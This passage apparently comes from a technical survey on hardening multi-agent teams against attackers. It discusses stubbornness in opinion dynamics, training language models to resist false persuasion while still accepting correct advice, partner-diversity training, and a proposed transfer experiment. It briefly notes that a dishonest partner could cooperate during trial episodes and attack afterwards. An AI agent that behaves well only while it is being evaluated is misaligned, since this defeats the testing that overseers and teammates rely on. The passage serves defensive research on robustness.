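Suppose three honest agents start at 0, an attacker never moves from 1, and each honest agent trusts the other three members equally. If every honest agent has a stubbornness of 0.2, they all settle at 0.57, more than halfway to the attacker. If hardening raises their stubbornness to 0.6, they settle at 0.18. If only one is hardened, it settles at 0.26 and its two partners at 0.46. The hardened agent protects its partners a little, but they pull it further towards the attacker than hardened partners would. Adding honest agents also helps, and eight with a stubbornness of 0.2 settle at 0.33.

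Stubborn agents also hold on to wrong opinions. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models argue about trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the better of two alternatives. One version used only examples of resisting bad advice, and another used equal numbers of these and examples of accepting good advice.

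When an adversary argued for a false claim, the original Llama-3.1-70B adopted it 60.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 15.1 per cent after resist-only training and 22.7 per cent after balanced training. But resist-only training did poorly on a mixture of good and bad advice because the model resisted both. Balanced training raised average accuracy on the mixture from 48.9 to 63.9 per cent across three models.

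In pairs of one large and one small model, balanced training raised average accuracy from 71.7 to 74.2 per cent. It also made the result depend much less on which model spoke first, and the benefit carried over from trivia to commonsense questions. The pairs included no attacker, so these results concern cooperation with an unequal partner, but they suggest that a test of hardened agents should include partners that are right when the agents are wrong.

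An agent can fail with some partners even when nothing attacks the team. In *NestRL* (2026), an agent built on GPT-6.1 always succeeded in a cooking task with partners that did not adapt to it. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time with adaptive partners that could prepare every recipe, but only 33 per cent of the time with adaptive partners that could not, because they couldn't always follow the agent's choice. If such a team failed under attack, a designer might blame the attacker for a failure caused mostly by poor coordination.

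### Training with varied partners

An agent that always trains with the same partners can learn habits that work only with them. Varied partners make such habits less useful, just as varied attackers make it less useful to cancel one particular attack. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, describe a method called Macop that generates the partners automatically. It looks for teammates $\mu$ that work badly with the current agents $\pi$ but well with somebody else. In simplified form, it solves

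$$\max_{\mu}\ \left[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\mu) - \alpha\,J(\pi,\mu) + \beta\,D(\mu)\right],$$

where $J$ is the return of the combined team, $\pi'$ is the best possible partner for $\mu$, $D$ rewards differences among the new teammates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

Without the first term, the method would produce saboteurs, much like a learned attacker. The current agents can't learn anything about cooperation from a teammate that earns 0 with everybody. If a teammate earns 10 with its ideal partner but 3 with the current agents, then the current agents are missing a skill.

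A low return also shows that a teammate is new. Suppose replacing a familiar teammate with another changes the probability of every course of play by at most 10 per cent. If rewards are never negative, the agents' expected return also changes by at most 10 per cent. A drop from 10 to 3 therefore means that the other teammate behaves differently from the familiar one.

Macop then trains the agents with the new teammates and repeats the search. It stops when the agents earn nearly as much with the least compatible new teammate as the new teammates earn on average with their ideal partners. In a game with three prey, the first four groups of teammates hunted only two of the prey. The second round produced a group that hunted the third. The search ended after seven rounds with 28 groups.

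Macop's agents share one network with several output layers, called heads, for different kinds of partner. When they meet a new partner, they play a few episodes with each head and keep the best one. Across eight scenarios, Macop's average improvement over simple continued training was 60 per cent, compared with 26 to 42 per cent for three other ways of generating partners. With a single head, the improvement was only 9 per cent. The agents needed both experience with varied partners and a way to switch between what they had learned from each.

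The test partners came from both Macop and its competitors, so every method was tested with some partners from its own training. All the partners were cooperative, and nobody altered any messages. Choosing a head by trial could even create a weakness, because a dishonest partner could cooperate during the trial episodes and attack afterwards.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested agents against unseen opponents on unseen levels. The thesis presents MAESTRO, which trains an agent on the combinations of level and opponent where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in the same situation. In one worked example, separately choosing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret gives a combination with a regret of 0.4, although another combination has 0.6.

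In a tagging game and a car race, MAESTRO agents did better overall than agents from six other training methods, on 13 levels and 21 tracks that none of them had trained on. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the level or track used in the test. Both games were two-player contests, and Samvelyan leaves cooperation to future work. For communicating teams, the lesson would be to choose attackers and partners together. In the star, for instance, an attacker next to a stubborn centre did no harm, so a team trained on that combination would learn little about attacks.

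### A small test of transfer

The corridor task would suit a fair comparison of fixed and learned training. It is cheap to simulate, and its messages are plain distances that unfamiliar robots can read. A team of five robots, with spare message slots for two more, could train in four ways:

1. without attacks;
2. with random noise, lost messages and rule-based lies;
3. with a live population of learned attackers;
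4. with attacks saved from the live population's training and replayed unchanged.

Comparing the last two would separate the effects of adaptation and variety. Each method should get the same computing time, including tuning. In the smaller Gold Panner, MA3C took 5 days and 3 hours to train, one learned attacker took 1 day and 6 hours, and training without attacks took 9 hours, although all three used the same number of training samples. With equal time, a designer could train several noise-hardened teams and keep the best. The total for the saved attacks should be given both with and without the time it took to produce them, since a later team could reuse them.

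After training, the designer would freeze the teams and test them in the original setting and in four others that each change one thing: double the attack budget, connect the robots in a ring, add two robots, or replace two robots with unhardened ones. In each setting, the designer would test every team without attacks, against the same fixed attacks, and against new attackers trained with a different method from the live population's. Four methods, five training runs per method, five settings, and three new attackers for each team in each setting would require $4 \times 5 \times 5 \times 3 = 300$ attackers. Training each for 500,000 steps would take 150 million simulation steps.

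The share of the protection that survives a change is

$$T = \frac{a'_H - a'_0}{a_H - a_0},$$

where $a_H$ and $a_0$ are the success rates under attack of the hardened and unhardened teams in the original setting, and $a'_H$ and $a'_0$ are the rates in the new one. If hardening raises success from 30 to 80 per cent in the original setting and from 40 to 60 per cent in the ring, then $T = 20/50 = 0.4$. A method that gains 10 points originally and 9 in the ring scores 0.9 but protects the ring less, so the gains themselves have to appear beside the ratio.

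If the saved attacks protected teams in the new settings as well as the live ones did, designers could share the saved attacks and skip most of the compute-heavy training. If live training protected teams better in the original setting but lost that advantage once two unhardened robots joined, it would probably be because the trained robots had learned to rely on one another's resistance.
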